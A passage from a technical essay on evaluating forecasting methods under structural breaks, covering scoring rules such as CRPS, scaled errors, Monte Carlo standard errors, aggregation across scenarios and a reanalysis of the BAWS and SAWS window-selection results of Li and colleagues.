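One of Patton's examples satisfies all three conditions. Each value of a series depends on the previous five values, and three models use one, two or five of these, each with the best possible coefficients for the values it uses. Models that use more values rank higher under every loss Patton uses from one family. The conditions are unlikely to hold in an application to US inflation. A survey of professional forecasters is slightly more accurate than a survey of consumers under squared error, but the ranking reverses under losses that penalise errors in one direction more heavily. All of the losses in both examples are consistent for the mean.

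Window methods generally meet only the first condition. A long window includes all the data in a shorter one, but every window forecast contains estimation error, and after a break the assumption that all its data have the same distribution is wrong. So disagreements are to be expected even between two rolling windows. Suppose that the variance alternates between 0.25 and 4 every 1,000 dates. A rolling window of k observations then has a total loss per regime of roughly

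squared error: 4.7 × k + 16,060 / k

QLIKE: 1.14 × k + 1,000 / k,

where the first term is the cost of recovering from a break and the second that of estimation error. The best window has about 59 observations under squared error and about 30 under QLIKE. Estimation error in the volatile regime is so large in absolute terms that a longer window is worthwhile under squared error, despite the slower recovery.

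Gneiting recommends that whoever requests a forecast should either disclose the loss in advance or name a target and use a loss that is consistent for it. Patton argues that forecasters need to know the exact loss, not just the target. In a simulation, this means fixing the loss in the plan, before anyone has seen which method does best under it. The loss also affects tuning, because a constant chosen under squared error may perform poorly under QLIKE.

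### Scores for whole distributions

Some methods forecast the entire distribution of the next value. The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is the squared gap between the forecast distribution function and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome, added up over all possible values. It also equals

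E|X − x| − ½ × E|X − X′|,

where x is the outcome and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. Lower values are better for both scores, and both are *proper*, which is the counterpart of consistency for distributions.

For a normal forecast with the correct mean, the expected logarithmic score exceeds its minimum by half the QLIKE of the variance forecast. A given relative error in the standard deviation therefore raises the expected score by the same amount in every regime. With the CRPS, the increase is proportional to the true standard deviation σ, and even a perfect normal forecast has an expected score of σ/√π, or 0.56σ. For perfect forecasts of A3, the middle regime covers 40% of the dates but contributes 51% of the total CRPS.

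Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, argue that averaging the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) over outcomes with different variances can lead to unintuitive rankings. In one of their examples, half the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.1 and half of 1. A model that forecasts the noisier half better will usually have the lower average CRPS, even if it forecasts the other half much worse. On pedestrian counts from 227 street segments in Stockholm, they found that leaving out the 20 or so busiest segments halved the average CRPS.

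Their alternative is the *scaled CRPS*. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it is

E|X − x| / E|X − X′| + ½ × ln E|X − X′|.

The first term divides the error by the spread that the forecast itself implied, and the second penalises a wide spread, so a forecaster cannot gain by exaggerating the uncertainty. For small errors in the mean or standard deviation, measured relative to σ, the expected loss is the same at every scale. If methods P and Q issue normal distributions with the correct mean and the variances given earlier, their average scores exceed those of perfect forecasts by these amounts:

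| Measure | Method P | Method Q | P relative to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the variance | 0.031 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| CRPS | 0.0050 | 0.0017 | 3.0 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.048 | 0.0067 | 7.2 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.020 | 0.0024 | 8.1 |

The CRPS gives more weight to the volatile regime than the logarithmic score and the scaled CRPS do, but far less than squared error on the variance does. The scores also differ in whether the direction of a break matters. If the forecaster misses a change in the standard deviation between 0.5 and 1, the expected CRPS increases by 0.046 whether the standard deviation rises or falls. The expected logarithmic score increases 2.5 times as much after a rise as after a fall, and the expected scaled CRPS 1.7 times as much.

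Scale dependence can also make it harder to identify the right model. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 dates with strongly varying volatility, and compared the true model with versions whose overall scale was too high or too low. The logarithmic score and the scaled CRPS identified the true model about equally often, and the CRPS considerably less often. All three would identify it in a long enough series, but in a short series a few volatile stretches account for much of the average CRPS.

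The scaled CRPS cannot score a single-number forecast, because such a forecast has no spread to divide by, whereas the ordinary CRPS of that forecast is its absolute error. The scaled version also fails when a forecast consists of simulated values that are all identical. An adaptive method that uses past observations as its forecast distribution would have this problem whenever it cut its window to one observation. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant inside the logarithm, but the result then depends on the constant.

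Scaling does not protect against outliers either. The scaled CRPS, like the CRPS, grows in proportion to the size of an extreme outcome, while the logarithmic score of a normal forecast grows with the square of that size. Bolin and Wallin also propose versions that cap the penalty, but a fixed cap makes the scores depend on scale again. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends their idea to forecasts of extremes such as heavy rainfall.

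Sometimes the dependence on scale is useful. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where weighting every county equally would give more importance to people in small counties. A bank whose losses are largest in volatile periods may also want those periods to count for more.

### Scaled errors after a variance break

Researchers who average over many series usually divide each series's errors by a measure of its variability. For example, Sprangers and colleagues used the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), dividing by the error of forecasts that repeat the value from one year earlier. Another common divisor is the error of a naive forecast that repeats the previous value.

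MASE divides a forecast's average absolute error by the average absolute error from repeating the previous value in past data, which may come from before a variance break. For independent normal data with standard deviation σ, repeating the previous value gives an average absolute error of 1.13σ, and forecasting the true median gives 0.80σ. The median forecast therefore has a MASE of 0.71 if the variance stays constant, 1.41 if the standard deviation doubles when the forecasts start, and 0.35 if it halves.

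On a single series this does no harm to the ranking, since every method's errors have the same divisor. The trouble starts when the experimenter averages over series. Suppose that the standard deviation doubles in one series and halves in another. Method A's absolute error is 10% above the minimum in the first series and at the minimum in the second. Method B's is at the minimum in the first and 30% above it in the second:

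| Divisor | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive error before the break | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Naive error at the new standard deviation | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The outdated divisor gives the series whose variance rose four times the weight of the other, and B does slightly better than A. With the current divisor, A is clearly better.

A jump in the mean can distort the divisor too. With 126 past months and forecasts that repeat the value from a year earlier, a jump of three standard deviations affects 12 of the 114 errors in the divisor and increases it by about 18% if the noise is independent. Every method's MASE would then fall by about 15%, wrongly implying that the break had made forecasting easier. In the study by Sprangers and colleagues, the error of the Seasonal Naive method did not change when the break was at least 18 months old, which suggests that they avoided this problem by using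 the same divisor with and without the break.

Updating the divisor is safe only if the divisor does not depend on the outcome being forecast. Gneiting proves that weighting a loss by a function of the outcome changes the best forecast. For example, if the outcome is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the mean is 2, but the forecast that minimises the expected squared percentage error is 1.2. Dividing a method's average score by a reference method's can cause similar problems. Bolin and Wallin note that such *skill scores* are generally improper even when the original score is proper.

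In a simulation, the experimenter can divide each absolute error by the true standard deviation at that date, or each squared error by the true variance. The experimenter knows both values before drawing the outcome, so the scaling doesn't change the best forecast. MASE uses absolute errors, so it still evaluates forecasts of the median. The mean and median can differ in skewed data, so comparing forecasts of the mean then requires the scaled squared errors.

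## How many repetitions, and how sure the ranking is

The *Monte Carlo standard error* measures the uncertainty in a simulated result due to the finite number of replications. It is the standard deviation the result would have across many repeats of the whole simulation, each with new random numbers. *Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on simulation, stresses that this error describes only the precision of the simulation, not the quality of the method, and that the experimenter controls it by choosing the number of replications.

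### The standard error of a simulated result

With N replications, the standard errors are:

bias at one date: √(V_t / N), where V_t is the variance of the forecasts

squared error at one date: standard deviation of the N squared errors / √N

difference in loss between two methods: standard deviation of the N differences / √N.

Morris and colleagues give the first two formulas, and the third applies the same rule to differences. On a calm date in setting A1, forecasts from the 250-observation window have a variance of 0.001, so with 1,000 replications the standard error of their estimated bias is 0.001.

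For a whole series, the experimenter should first add up the losses within each replication and then calculate the standard deviation of the N totals, because only the replications are independent of one another. Losses on neighbouring dates are not independent, since two successive forecasts from a 250-observation window share 249 observations. In a series without breaks, treating the 1,500 dates in each of 1,000 replications as 1.5 million independent results would make the standard error of this window's mean squared error about 13 times too small.

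Mean absolute bias needs a different approach, because it takes absolute values after averaging over replications. The experimenter can draw whole replications at random with replacement, recalculate the measure, and repeat this a few hundred times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error.

Sometimes even the replications are not independent. If an experimenter draws 50 break patterns, simulates 20 series for each, and wants to generalise to other patterns, the standard error should be calculated from the 50 pattern averages. If all replications share a single path of the mean, as they seem to in Li and colleagues' random-step setting, adding more of them cannot reveal how much the results would vary between paths.

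### Running every method on the same series

The noise floor is the same for all methods, but it still varies from one series to the next. For normal data, a squared deviation from the mean has a variance of 2σ⁴. Over the forecast dates of A3, these variances add up to

2 × (300 × 0.25² + 600 × 1² + 600 × 0.49²) = 1,526,

so the floor has a standard deviation of about 39 per replication. Averaging over 1,000 replications reduces this to 1.2. If two methods forecast separate sets of 1,000 series, the floor alone gives the difference in their cumulative loss (CL) a standard error of about 1.7.

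If both methods forecast the same series, the floor cancels. For forecasts f_A and f_B, outcomes x and true means θ, the difference in CL in one replication is

CL_A − CL_B = CR_A − CR_B − 2 × Σ_t (x_t − θ_t)(f_A,t − f_B,t).

The last term averages to zero but adds noise whenever the forecasts differ. Comparing cumulative excess risk (CR) directly removes this term too. These are approximate figures for the windows of 250 and 500 in A3, including the randomness of the forecasts themselves:

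| Comparison | Standard deviation per replication | Standard error with 1,000 replications | Replications for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL, separate series | 80 | 2.5 | 25,600 |
| CL, same series | 30 | 1.0 | 3,700 |
| CR, same series | 18 | 0.6 | 1,300 |

All three comparisons would identify the better window here, because the expected difference is about 415. But the difference between two good adaptive methods may be only 2 or 3, and running them on separate series could easily produce the wrong ranking.

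Li and colleagues almost certainly tested their methods on the same simulated series. In the setting with random steps, CL minus CR for the mean is between 375.19 and 375.29 for all six methods. If each method had been tested on separate series, the noise floor would have varied between methods, and any two of these values would typically have differed by about 0.6.

Sharing series also helps when comparing the variances of two methods' forecasts. White (2010), in *simsum*, gives the standard error of the ratio R of two such variances as approximately

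2R × √((1 − ρ²) / (N − 1)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' forecasts. In a calm regime, the variance of the 250-observation window is twice that of the 500-observation window, and ρ² is 0.5. The standard error of the ratio with 1,000 replications is then 0.09 on shared series and 0.13 on separate ones.

This formula assumes that the forecasts are jointly normal. White tested it on two estimators whose joint distribution was far from normal, and the formula's standard error was about a third of the correct size. A robust version that does not assume normality worked well. Adaptive methods need either the robust version or resampling of whole replications, because their forecasts are usually close to the target but occasionally far from it.

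A method that draws its own random numbers, as BAWS does for its bootstrap, can change the next simulated series if it shares a seed with the data. The experimenter can avoid this by generating and storing all the series first, or by using separate seeds, as in SynForecast.

Morris and colleagues warn that some programs reset the seed internally, which can make supposedly independent replications nearly identical. They also warn that choosing a new seed for every replication can produce overlapping series. In their demonstration with series of four values, the second series repeated three values of the first. They recommend setting the seed once and storing the generator's state at the start of each replication. An experimenter can then rerun any replication that failed, or continue from the final state if the results are not yet precise enough.

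### Choosing the number of replications

The required number follows from a target for the standard error:

N = (standard deviation per replication / target standard error)².

The standard deviation can come from a small pilot run. In an example by Morris and colleagues, a pilot suggested that the estimates had a standard deviation of at most 0.2. They wanted the standard error of the bias to be below 0.005, so they needed (0.2/0.005)² = 1,600 replications. Halving the target would have required four times as many.

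The relevant standard deviation is that of the difference between the two methods that matter most. If a difference of 2 in CR would affect the choice of method, a standard error of 0.5 would make that difference equal to four standard errors. If the differences are roughly normal, a pilot of 100 replications estimates their standard deviation to within about 7%, and therefore the number of replications needed, N, to within about 14%.

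Li and colleagues do not report Monte Carlo standard errors in their tables, but readers can calculate how variable the results would have to be to put a ranking in doubt. In A1, SAWS has a CR for the mean that is 3.1 lower than that of BAWS. With 1,000 replications, this gap would be less than two standard errors only if the difference between the methods had a standard deviation above 49 across replications. That is about three times the average CR of either method, so the ranking is probably right unless a few replications went very badly. In the random-step setting, BAWS leads by 1.5, and a standard deviation of 24 would put this lead in doubt. That is about the size of each method's average CR, so the lead is less secure, even for that one path.

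### When a few replications go badly wrong

An adaptive method can perform well in most replications and miss a break entirely in a few. Suppose that in A1, method A detects the jump quickly in 98% of replications, with a CR of 8. In the other 2%, it misses the jump and behaves like the full window, with a CR of 500. Method B has a CR of 15 in every replication.

| | Mean CR | Median CR | Share of replications with the lower CR |
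|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 17.8 | 8 | 98% |
| Method B | 15 | 15 | 2% |

B has the lower mean, but A has the lower median and beats B in nearly every replication. Even with 1,000 replications, the difference of 2.8 between the means has a standard error of 2.2, so A could well appear to have the lower mean too. With 10,000 replications, the standard error would be 0.7.

Pilot runs are unreliable in such cases. A pilot of 50 replications has a 36% chance of containing no missed break, and a handful of replications would then look like enough. Stopping as soon as the estimated standard error looks small has the same weakness, because samples without a failure have both a low standard error and a low mean. Even if a method never fails in 1,000 replications, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%. Since each failure adds nearly 500 to the CR, that rate would raise the mean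 CR by about 1.5.

*Performance Measures* suggests the median, or a mean that leaves out the most extreme results, because both are less sensitive to occasional large errors. In this example, leaving out the highest and lowest 5% would give A an average of 8 and hide its main weakness. The ordinary mean should remain the main result for a forecaster who pays for every error, such as a bank. The median is more useful for describing what happens on a typical series.

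Quantiles of the loss show how bad an unlucky series can be, but they can miss rare failures. Method A's 95th percentile is still 8, and only the 99th reveals its failures. A failure rate is clearer if the experimenter defines failure in advance, for instance as a window that still contains data from before a large jump 100 dates after it. The share of replications in which a method wins is easy to understand, but it ignores the size of the differences, so it should appear only alongside the mean difference. Failure rates and win shares have a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the rate or share and N is the number of replications. This is 0.4 percentage points for a rate of 2% and 1,000 replications.

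For some losses, the mean is not a usable summary. With windows of one or two observations, average QLIKE does not converge as repetitions are added, because its expected value is infinite. With three or four observations, the expected value is finite but the variance is not, so the usual standard error is meaningless. With windows this short, the experimenter should report quantiles or, better, set a longer minimum window.

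Plotting the individual results helps to find such problems. Morris and colleagues describe a procedure that was unbiased on average, although its estimates formed two clusters, one on each side of the true value, and almost none were close to it. An adaptive method could show the same pattern if it missed upward and downward jumps equally often. Siepe and colleagues also recommend looking at medians, quantiles and the full distribution, partly because these can uncover errors in the simulation itself.

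Sometimes a method returns no forecast, for example because a volatility model fails to converge. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) point out in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* that dropping the failed runs can favour the method that failed, since failures tend to occur on difficult data. If method A returned an error in the 2% of replications with a missed break, and the experimenter dropped them, A's mean CR would fall from 17.8 to 8 and it would appear to beat B easily.

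Morris and colleagues suggest evaluating a method together with what an analyst would do if it failed. For example, a forecaster might reuse the previous forecast or switch to the full window. The experimenter should choose this fallback in advance and report how often the method used it.

### Averaging across scenarios

Settings with larger jumps or more noise have larger losses, so averages over several settings depend on how the experimenter combines them. One option is to average each method's loss and then take the ratio. Another is to take the ratio in each setting and average the ratios. For the published CR of forecasts of the mean, the results are:

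| Setting or summary | BAWS relative to SAWS | SAWS relative to BAWS |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.21 | 0.83 |
| A2 | 1.84 | 0.54 |
| A3 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Ratio of the average losses | 0.37 | 2.71 |
| Average of the loss ratios | 1.09 | 2.00 |
| Geometric mean of the loss ratios | 0.78 | 1.28 |

By the ratio of average losses, BAWS has a 63% lower CR than SAWS, mostly because of A3, which accounts for 89% of SAWS's total. With the average of the loss ratios, each method looks worse when the other is the reference. BAWS is 9% worse than SAWS if SAWS is the reference, but SAWS is 100% worse than BAWS if BAWS is the reference. This happens because a ratio can be arbitrarily far above 1 but can't fall below zero.

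The geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three ratios, avoids this contradiction because swapping the methods turns 0.78 into 1/0.78 = 1.28. But the geometric mean gives halving the loss in an easy setting the same weight as halving it in a difficult one, even if the losses differ greatly in size. The ratio of averages is the better choice for a user who expects to face the three settings equally often and cares about total loss.

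Bartoš and colleagues recommend ranks or relative scores when losses in different settings are on different scales. By rank, SAWS beats BAWS in two of the three settings, even though it loses the third by much more than it wins the other two. Bartoš and colleagues also warn that adding redundant scenarios can shift an overall score. Adding two more settings just like A2 would raise the geometric mean for BAWS from 0.78 to 1.10 and put SAWS ahead.

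No formula can determine how common each kind of break is outside the simulation. Morris and colleagues advise against averaging performance across scenarios with different true parameter values. Bartoš and colleagues accept overall scores as a description, but consider it more useful to rule out poor methods and show which conditions favour each remaining one. Here, the individual ratios are more informative than any summary because SAWS does better when the variance is constant and BAWS does much better when it changes.

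### Why tests for a single series answer a different question

Real data provide only one series, so the evidence has to come from the methods' losses at different dates. The Diebold–Mariano test (1995) takes the difference between two methods' losses at each date and tests whether the true mean difference could be zero. Its standard error allows for correlation between differences at nearby dates. When the variance changes, variants of the test adjust the standard error or reweight the differences so that volatile periods do not distort the result.

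These tests concern the average loss difference in one series, with its particular breaks. In A1, the full window is slightly better than the 250-observation window before the jump and much worse after it, so a test on data up to date 1,000 concerns a different average from a test on the whole series. In a simulation, the experimenter wants the average over all the series the rule could produce, and can estimate its uncertainty directly from the independent replications.

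Statistical significance is also less informative in a simulation, because the experimenter can make almost any nonzero difference significant by adding replications. The size of the difference and its standard error are more useful. Running the Diebold–Mariano test on each replication separately can still be useful, because it would show how often an analyst with one series would correctly identify the better method.

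Tests for a *forecast breakdown* check whether a single method's accuracy has changed. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (Kreye and Sibbertsen, 2024) reviews several. Giacomini and Rossi's test compares a model's average loss on the data used to fit it with its average loss on later data. Perron and Yamamoto's test checks for a change in the average loss at an unknown date within the later period.

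With squared loss, a change in variance alone can trigger such a test. If the mean stays at 1 while the standard deviation doubles from 0.5 to 1, the expected loss from always forecasting the true mean rises from 0.25 to 1. The test may correctly detect a breakdown, but no other forecast of the mean would have done better. Kreye and Sibbertsen also note that a detected breakdown does not necessarily mean that the model needs to change.

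The tests can also miss a change in loss when a method adapts, because rolling and full windows take in the new data and make the change harder to detect. For this reason, Kreye and Sibbertsen follow Perron and Yamamoto in fitting the model once and keeping it fixed. A test result for a fixed model is therefore little help in choosing a window.

Dependence also makes it harder to test for changes in accuracy. Kreye and Sibbertsen study series with *long memory*, in which correlations fade very slowly. In their simulations where accuracy did not change, Perron and Yamamoto's test detected a change too often in every case. Kreye and Sibbertsen's version of the test, which allows for long memory, had error rates closer to the intended ones. They applied it to electricity prices and found a breakdown in Europe during the energy crisis that began in 2021, but mixed results for the United States.

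### Planning and reporting

Researchers rarely report Monte Carlo standard errors. White cites a survey by Koehler, Brown and Haneuse in which only 8 of 323 articles with simulations, published in three statistics journals in 2007, reported them. Morris and colleagues reviewed a sample of 100 medical simulation studies from 2015, and 93 did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors. They assessed how 87 of the studies chose the number of replications, and only four of these gave any justification. The most common numbers of replications were 500 and 1,000.

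Psychology is similar. Siepe and colleagues examined 321 articles from three journals in 2021 and 2022, and found simulation studies in 100. Many did not justify the number of replications, report the Monte Carlo uncertainty or provide code. Bartoš and colleagues still describe such reporting as rare, and consider its omission especially harmful when slow methods limit a study to few replications.

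To save space, a table's caption can give only the largest standard error, an option Morris and colleagues mention. They also advise against printing more digits than the standard errors justify. Li and colleagues give the CR of the 250-observation window in A1 as 85.5601, but its standard error is about 0.2, so 85.6 would be precise enough. For a ranking, the standard errors of the differences between methods are more useful than those of the individual results, because readers cannot calculate the standard error of a difference from the individual ones when the methods are tested on the same series.

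Siepe and colleagues turned the five-part ADEMP scheme into ADEMP-PreReg, a template for planning a study and preregistering it, which means recording the plan publicly before running the study. The template includes formulas for standard errors and the number of replications. It is now part of a wider collection, according to the Center for Open Science's *Introducing the Simulation Studies Preregistration Template*.

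The plan for a comparison of window methods should specify the main loss, the most important pair of methods and the target standard error of their difference. It should also define a failed replication and specify what happens when a method returns no forecast, and whether and how to combine results from different scenarios. Researchers should decide how to combine scenarios before they see the results, because the figures for BAWS and SAWS could support an overall win for either method, depending on that choice.

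*Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) describes preregistration as a proposed way to limit researchers' freedom to choose data-generating processes, methods, measures and which results to report. It offers weaker protection for simulations than for clinical trials, because a researcher can run a simulation privately in an afternoon and then register the design that worked. Others can check the numbers using published code and new random seeds, but they can't check whether the researcher tried other designs first.

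Bartoš and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, in which researchers maintain a shared collection of simulated data, methods and performance measures. Someone with a new method would run it on the existing data and add the results, without designing new tests or rerunning the competitors. Bartoš and colleagues have built a prototype for methods that correct for publication bias. A similar collection for forecasting under breaks could start with A1 to A3, Huang and Wang's series and the random-break designs of Eklund and colleagues. It would need to store each method's loss in every replication, not just the averages, so that later researchers could calculate paired differences and their standard errors. It would also need new series from time to time, because developers could otherwise tune their methods to the existing ones.

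## When the measures disagree about the best method

Li and colleagues compare six methods: BAWS, SAWS, three rolling windows and the full window. Five of the six come first somewhere in their main results, depending on the measure, the target and the data. Only the 500-observation window never does. These are the winners in the three settings with abrupt breaks:

| Target and setting | Lowest MAB | Lowest variance | Lowest MSE, CR and CL |
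|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, A1 | BAWS | Full window | SAWS |
| Mean, A2 | SAWS | Full window | SAWS |
| Mean, A3 | SAWS | Full window | BAWS |
| VaR, A1 | Window of 250 | Full window | BAWS |
| VaR, A2 | BAWS | Full window | BAWS |
| VaR, A3 | BAWS | Full window | BAWS |

In every row, the full window has the lowest variance, because it uses the most data, but also the highest MSE and CR. Variance alone is a poor basis for ranking methods, since a constant forecast has zero variance however inaccurate it is.

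### Forecasts of the mean

| Setting | Measure | BAWS | SAWS | 250 | 500 | 750 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | MAB | 0.0077 | 0.0083 | 0.085 | 0.168 | 0.251 | 0.463 |
| | Variance | 0.0079 | 0.0073 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| | CR | 17.9 | 14.8 | 85.6 | 168 | 252 | 502 |
| A2 | MAB | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.251 | 0.501 | 0.711 | 0.774 |
| | Variance | 0.0086 | 0.0088 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
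| | CR | 41.7 | 22.6 | 420 | 836 | 1,188 | 1,201 |
| A3 | MAB | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.252 | 0.501 | 0.711 | 0.774 |
| | Variance | 0.0227 | 0.1941 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| | CR | 64.2 | 297.8 | 423 | 838 | 1,189 | 1,202 |

In A3, the best method depends on the measure. SAWS has the lowest MAB, the full window has the lowest variance, and BAWS has the lowest CR and CL. The CR of SAWS is 4.6 times that of BAWS, but its CL is only 1.2 times as high (1,266 against 1,035), because both CLs include the same noise floor of 969. SAWS exceeds BAWS by a little over 230 in both CR and CL.

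Splitting CR into squared bias and variance helps to explain the order. The last column below shows the average variance of the data divided by that of the forecasts. This ratio is the number of independent observations whose average would be as precise as the forecasts.

| Setting | Method | Squared bias, summed | Variance, summed | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | BAWS | 6.1 | 11.9 | 32 |
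| A1 | SAWS | 3.9 | 11.0 | 34 |
| A2 | BAWS | 28.8 | 12.9 | 29 |
| A2 | SAWS | 9.4 | 13.2 | 28 |
| A3 | BAWS | 30.1 | 34.1 | 28 |
| A3 | SAWS | 6.6 | 291.2 | 3 |

In A3, SAWS forecasts are about as imprecise as averages of three observations. Its preset threshold does not adjust to the noise level, so the rise in variance causes many false alarms. The false alarms add variance but almost no bias, which is why SAWS can have both the lowest MAB and a very high CR.

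SAWS does worse than BAWS in A3 because its windows are too short. Its squared bias is less than a quarter of that of BAWS, so it mixes data from before and after a break less. This doesn't support the explanation of Li and colleagues, who write that BAWS has the advantage because its threshold reduces the risk of choosing windows that mix old and new data.

SAWS wins in A2, which has the same means as A3 but constant variance, because it reacts faster. The sum of the squared jumps is 1 in A1 and 5 in A2 and A3. Dividing the squared bias of BAWS by this sum gives 6.1 in A1, 5.8 in A2 and 6.0 in A3. So after each break, BAWS accumulates about as much squared bias as if its error equaled the full jump for six dates, whatever the size of the jump. For SAWS the ratios are 3.9, 1.9 and 1.3, and no method can get below 1.

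The candidate windows are a likely reason. In their experiments, Huang and Wang use a version of SAWS with candidate windows of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it can detect a large jump from a single new observation. One date after the mean rises from 0 to 2, the expected squared gap is about 4, well above the threshold of about 2.2 for a window of one. BAWS needs a longer minimum window because resampling a single observation always returns the same value. In the example grid of Li and colleagues, short windows increase in steps of five. For the first few dates after a break, even the shortest window may therefore contain data from before the break, and the jump then inflates that window's bootstrap threshold.

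Adding variance breaks barely changes the squared bias of either method. In A3, the squared bias of SAWS is still 23 lower, but its variance is 257 higher, which reverses the order of the two methods.

The measure also affects how large a difference seems. Li and colleagues describe BAWS as slightly worse than SAWS in A1 and A2. In A2, that is fair for CL, which is 5% higher for BAWS than for SAWS, but not for CR, which is 84% higher.

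The remaining disagreement, in A1, is probably due to sampling error. BAWS has the lower MAB there and SAWS the lower squared bias, but the MABs differ by only 0.0006, and sampling error in the average forecasts could raise either one by up to about 0.002.

### Forecasts of Value-at-Risk

| Setting | Measure | BAWS | SAWS | 250 | 500 | 750 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | MAB | 0.060 | 0.160 | 0.048 | 0.097 | 0.136 | 0.254 |
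| | MSE | 0.019 | 0.072 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.125 |
| | CR | 5.0 | 20.4 | 7.8 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 35.4 |
| A2 | MAB | 0.085 | 0.437 | 0.181 | 0.359 | 0.486 | 0.607 |
| | MSE | 0.059 | 0.373 | 0.156 | 0.303 | 0.393 | 0.503 |
| | CR | 12.0 | 31.5 | 26.3 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 72.6 |
| A3 | MAB | 0.081 | 0.128 | 0.084 | 0.165 | 0.235 | 0.376 |
| | MSE | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.102 | 0.143 | 0.287 |
| | CR | 7.4 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 59.8 |

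Li and colleagues write that BAWS has the lowest absolute bias for VaR in all three settings, but in A1 the 250-observation window has a lower one. BAWS still has the lower MSE because its bias, though it lasts longer, is smaller on each affected date, and squaring penalises larger biases more heavily. The published figures would result from a bias of 0.49 on 146 dates for the 250-observation window and 0.23 on 393 dates for BAWS.

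BAWS is slow to remove the last of this bias because a partly outdated window still forecasts the quantile well after an upward jump. If half of the window predates the jump, the forecast is only 0.18 too low, which raises the expected check loss by about 0.004 per date. By a rough calculation, the BAWS threshold is also about 0.004 when 75 new observations are available, so the method often keeps such a window.

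In A1, SAWS has a slightly higher MSE than the 750-observation window (0.0722 against 0.0710) but a slightly lower CR (20.4 against 20.8). This reversal may be due to chance. The tables give no standard errors, but with 1,000 replications the gap in CR would be less than two standard errors if the difference in CR between the methods had a standard deviation of more than about 6.4 across replications. That is plausible when both CRs average about 20.

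The same two methods differ much more in A2. Their MSEs are similar, at 0.373 and 0.393, but SAWS has a CR of 31.5 and the 750-observation window has a CR of 54.5. Check loss penalizes forecasts that are too low far more than forecasts that are too high, so the direction of the errors could explain the gap.

One way to test this is to calculate the errors in the second regime, after the mean has fallen from 1 to 0, when old data make the forecasts too high. The calculation ignores sampling noise and assumes that SAWS keeps all earlier data throughout that regime, as its high threshold for VaR suggests. Subtracting the results from the published totals leaves the errors on all other dates. Most of these errors come after the jump from 0 to 2, when old data make the forecasts too low.

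| | SAWS | Window of 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the second regime, summed | 512 | 431 |
| Squared error on other dates, summed | 48 | 158 |
| CR in the second regime | 21.4 | 18.9 |
| CR on other dates | 10.1 | 35.6 |

Direction does explain the gap. In the second regime, each unit of squared error adds about 0.04 to the CR of either method. On the other dates, it adds about five times as much: 0.21 for SAWS and 0.23 for the 750-observation window. More than 90% of SAWS's squared error falls in the second regime. On the other dates, the 750-observation window has over three times as much squared error as SAWS, because it still contains old data at the end of the series.

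The figure of 0.21 also supports the assumption about SAWS, because forecasts that are 0.5 to 1 too low have a loss of between 0.17 and 0.24 per unit of squared error. Saving the signed errors, or running A2 again with every jump reversed, would test the assumption more directly.

Variance breaks have opposite effects on SAWS for the two targets. From A2 to A3, its CR rises from 23 to 298 for the mean but falls from 31.5 to 9.6 for VaR, largely because the VaR target hardly moves at the first break in A3. Results for one target alone therefore can't establish whether SAWS handles variance breaks well or badly.

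Bias and CR also favor different methods when the mean drifts. When the mean takes a small random step at every date, BAWS has a slightly lower MAB for VaR than the 250-observation window (0.122 against 0.125) but a higher CR (5.4 against 4.9). Its forecasts also have a higher variance (0.0077 against 0.0047), and this outweighs its small advantage in bias.

### The S&P 500 and the choice of period

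For the S&P 500, the ranking depends on the period. Li and colleagues report the average loss for the whole period, from December 28, 2006 to October 30, 2025, and for three episodes. They plot the financial crisis from July 2007 to the end of 2009, the Covid-19 episode from December 2019 to the end of 2020, and the tariff episode from January to October 2025. If the averages cover the same dates, subtraction gives the losses on all other dates:

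| Period | BAWS | SAWS | 250 | 500 | 750 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.36 | 2.41 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| Financial crisis | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 3.83 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
| Covid-19 | 4.05 | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.11 | 4.22 | 4.14 |
| Tariffs | 2.31 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 2.33 |
| All other dates | 1.95 | 2.04 | 1.99 | 2.04 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

BAWS leads over the whole period mainly because of the ordinary dates, which make up about three quarters of the total. SAWS has the lowest loss in the two largest crises but the highest of all six methods on ordinary dates. It would match BAWS overall only if nearly half of all dates fell in crises like those of 2008 and 2020, and only about a fifth do.

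The crisis results for SAWS also depend on its tuning. Li and colleagues tried seven values of the constant C. SAWS beats BAWS in the financial crisis only with C = 0.05, and in the Covid-19 episode only with C = 0.05 or 0.10. In the tariff episode, the 750-observation window beats BAWS by only 0.01 over about 200 trading days, which is weak evidence that it is better even in that kind of market.

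Judging methods only by their performance in crises can mislead, even though risk forecasts matter most then, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. In their simulation, each outcome is the sum of a component that forecasters can know, with a variance of 1/3, and noise with a variance of 2/3. One forecaster issues the known component, which is the best possible forecast of the mean. An "extremist" always adds 2.5 to that component.

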